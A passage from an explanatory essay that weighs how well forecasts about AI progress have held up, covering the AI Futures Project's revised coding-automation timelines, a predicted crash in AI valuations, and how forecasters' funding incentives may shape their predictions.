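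The AI Futures Project has missed in both directions. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, predicted that AI would match the best human programmers by early 2027. When the group graded its predictions for 2025, it found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as it expected. Its new model in December 2025 put full automation of coding about three years later than the old one had, but by April 2026 Kokotajlo had moved his own date about a year and a half earlier. These changes show that the group responds to evidence, but they also suggest that a forecast of "mid-2028" can't be relied on to within a year.

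Sceptical predictions about business are harder to judge because they often have no deadline. Bouchard called a crash in AI companies' valuations inevitable but didn't say when it would happen. In September 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. A crash could still come, even if the technology worked, since investors can overpay for something useful.

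Both kinds of miss fit the idea that AI improves faster on scored tasks than on unscored ones, but who made the forecasts may explain part of the pattern. The panels that were too cautious had no products to sell, while Amodei and Altman were raising money. The predictions about work also used poor measures. Even if AI had written 90% of all code by September 2025, as Amodei expected, that would have shown little about how much useful software was produced, since releases have risen much less than coding activity.
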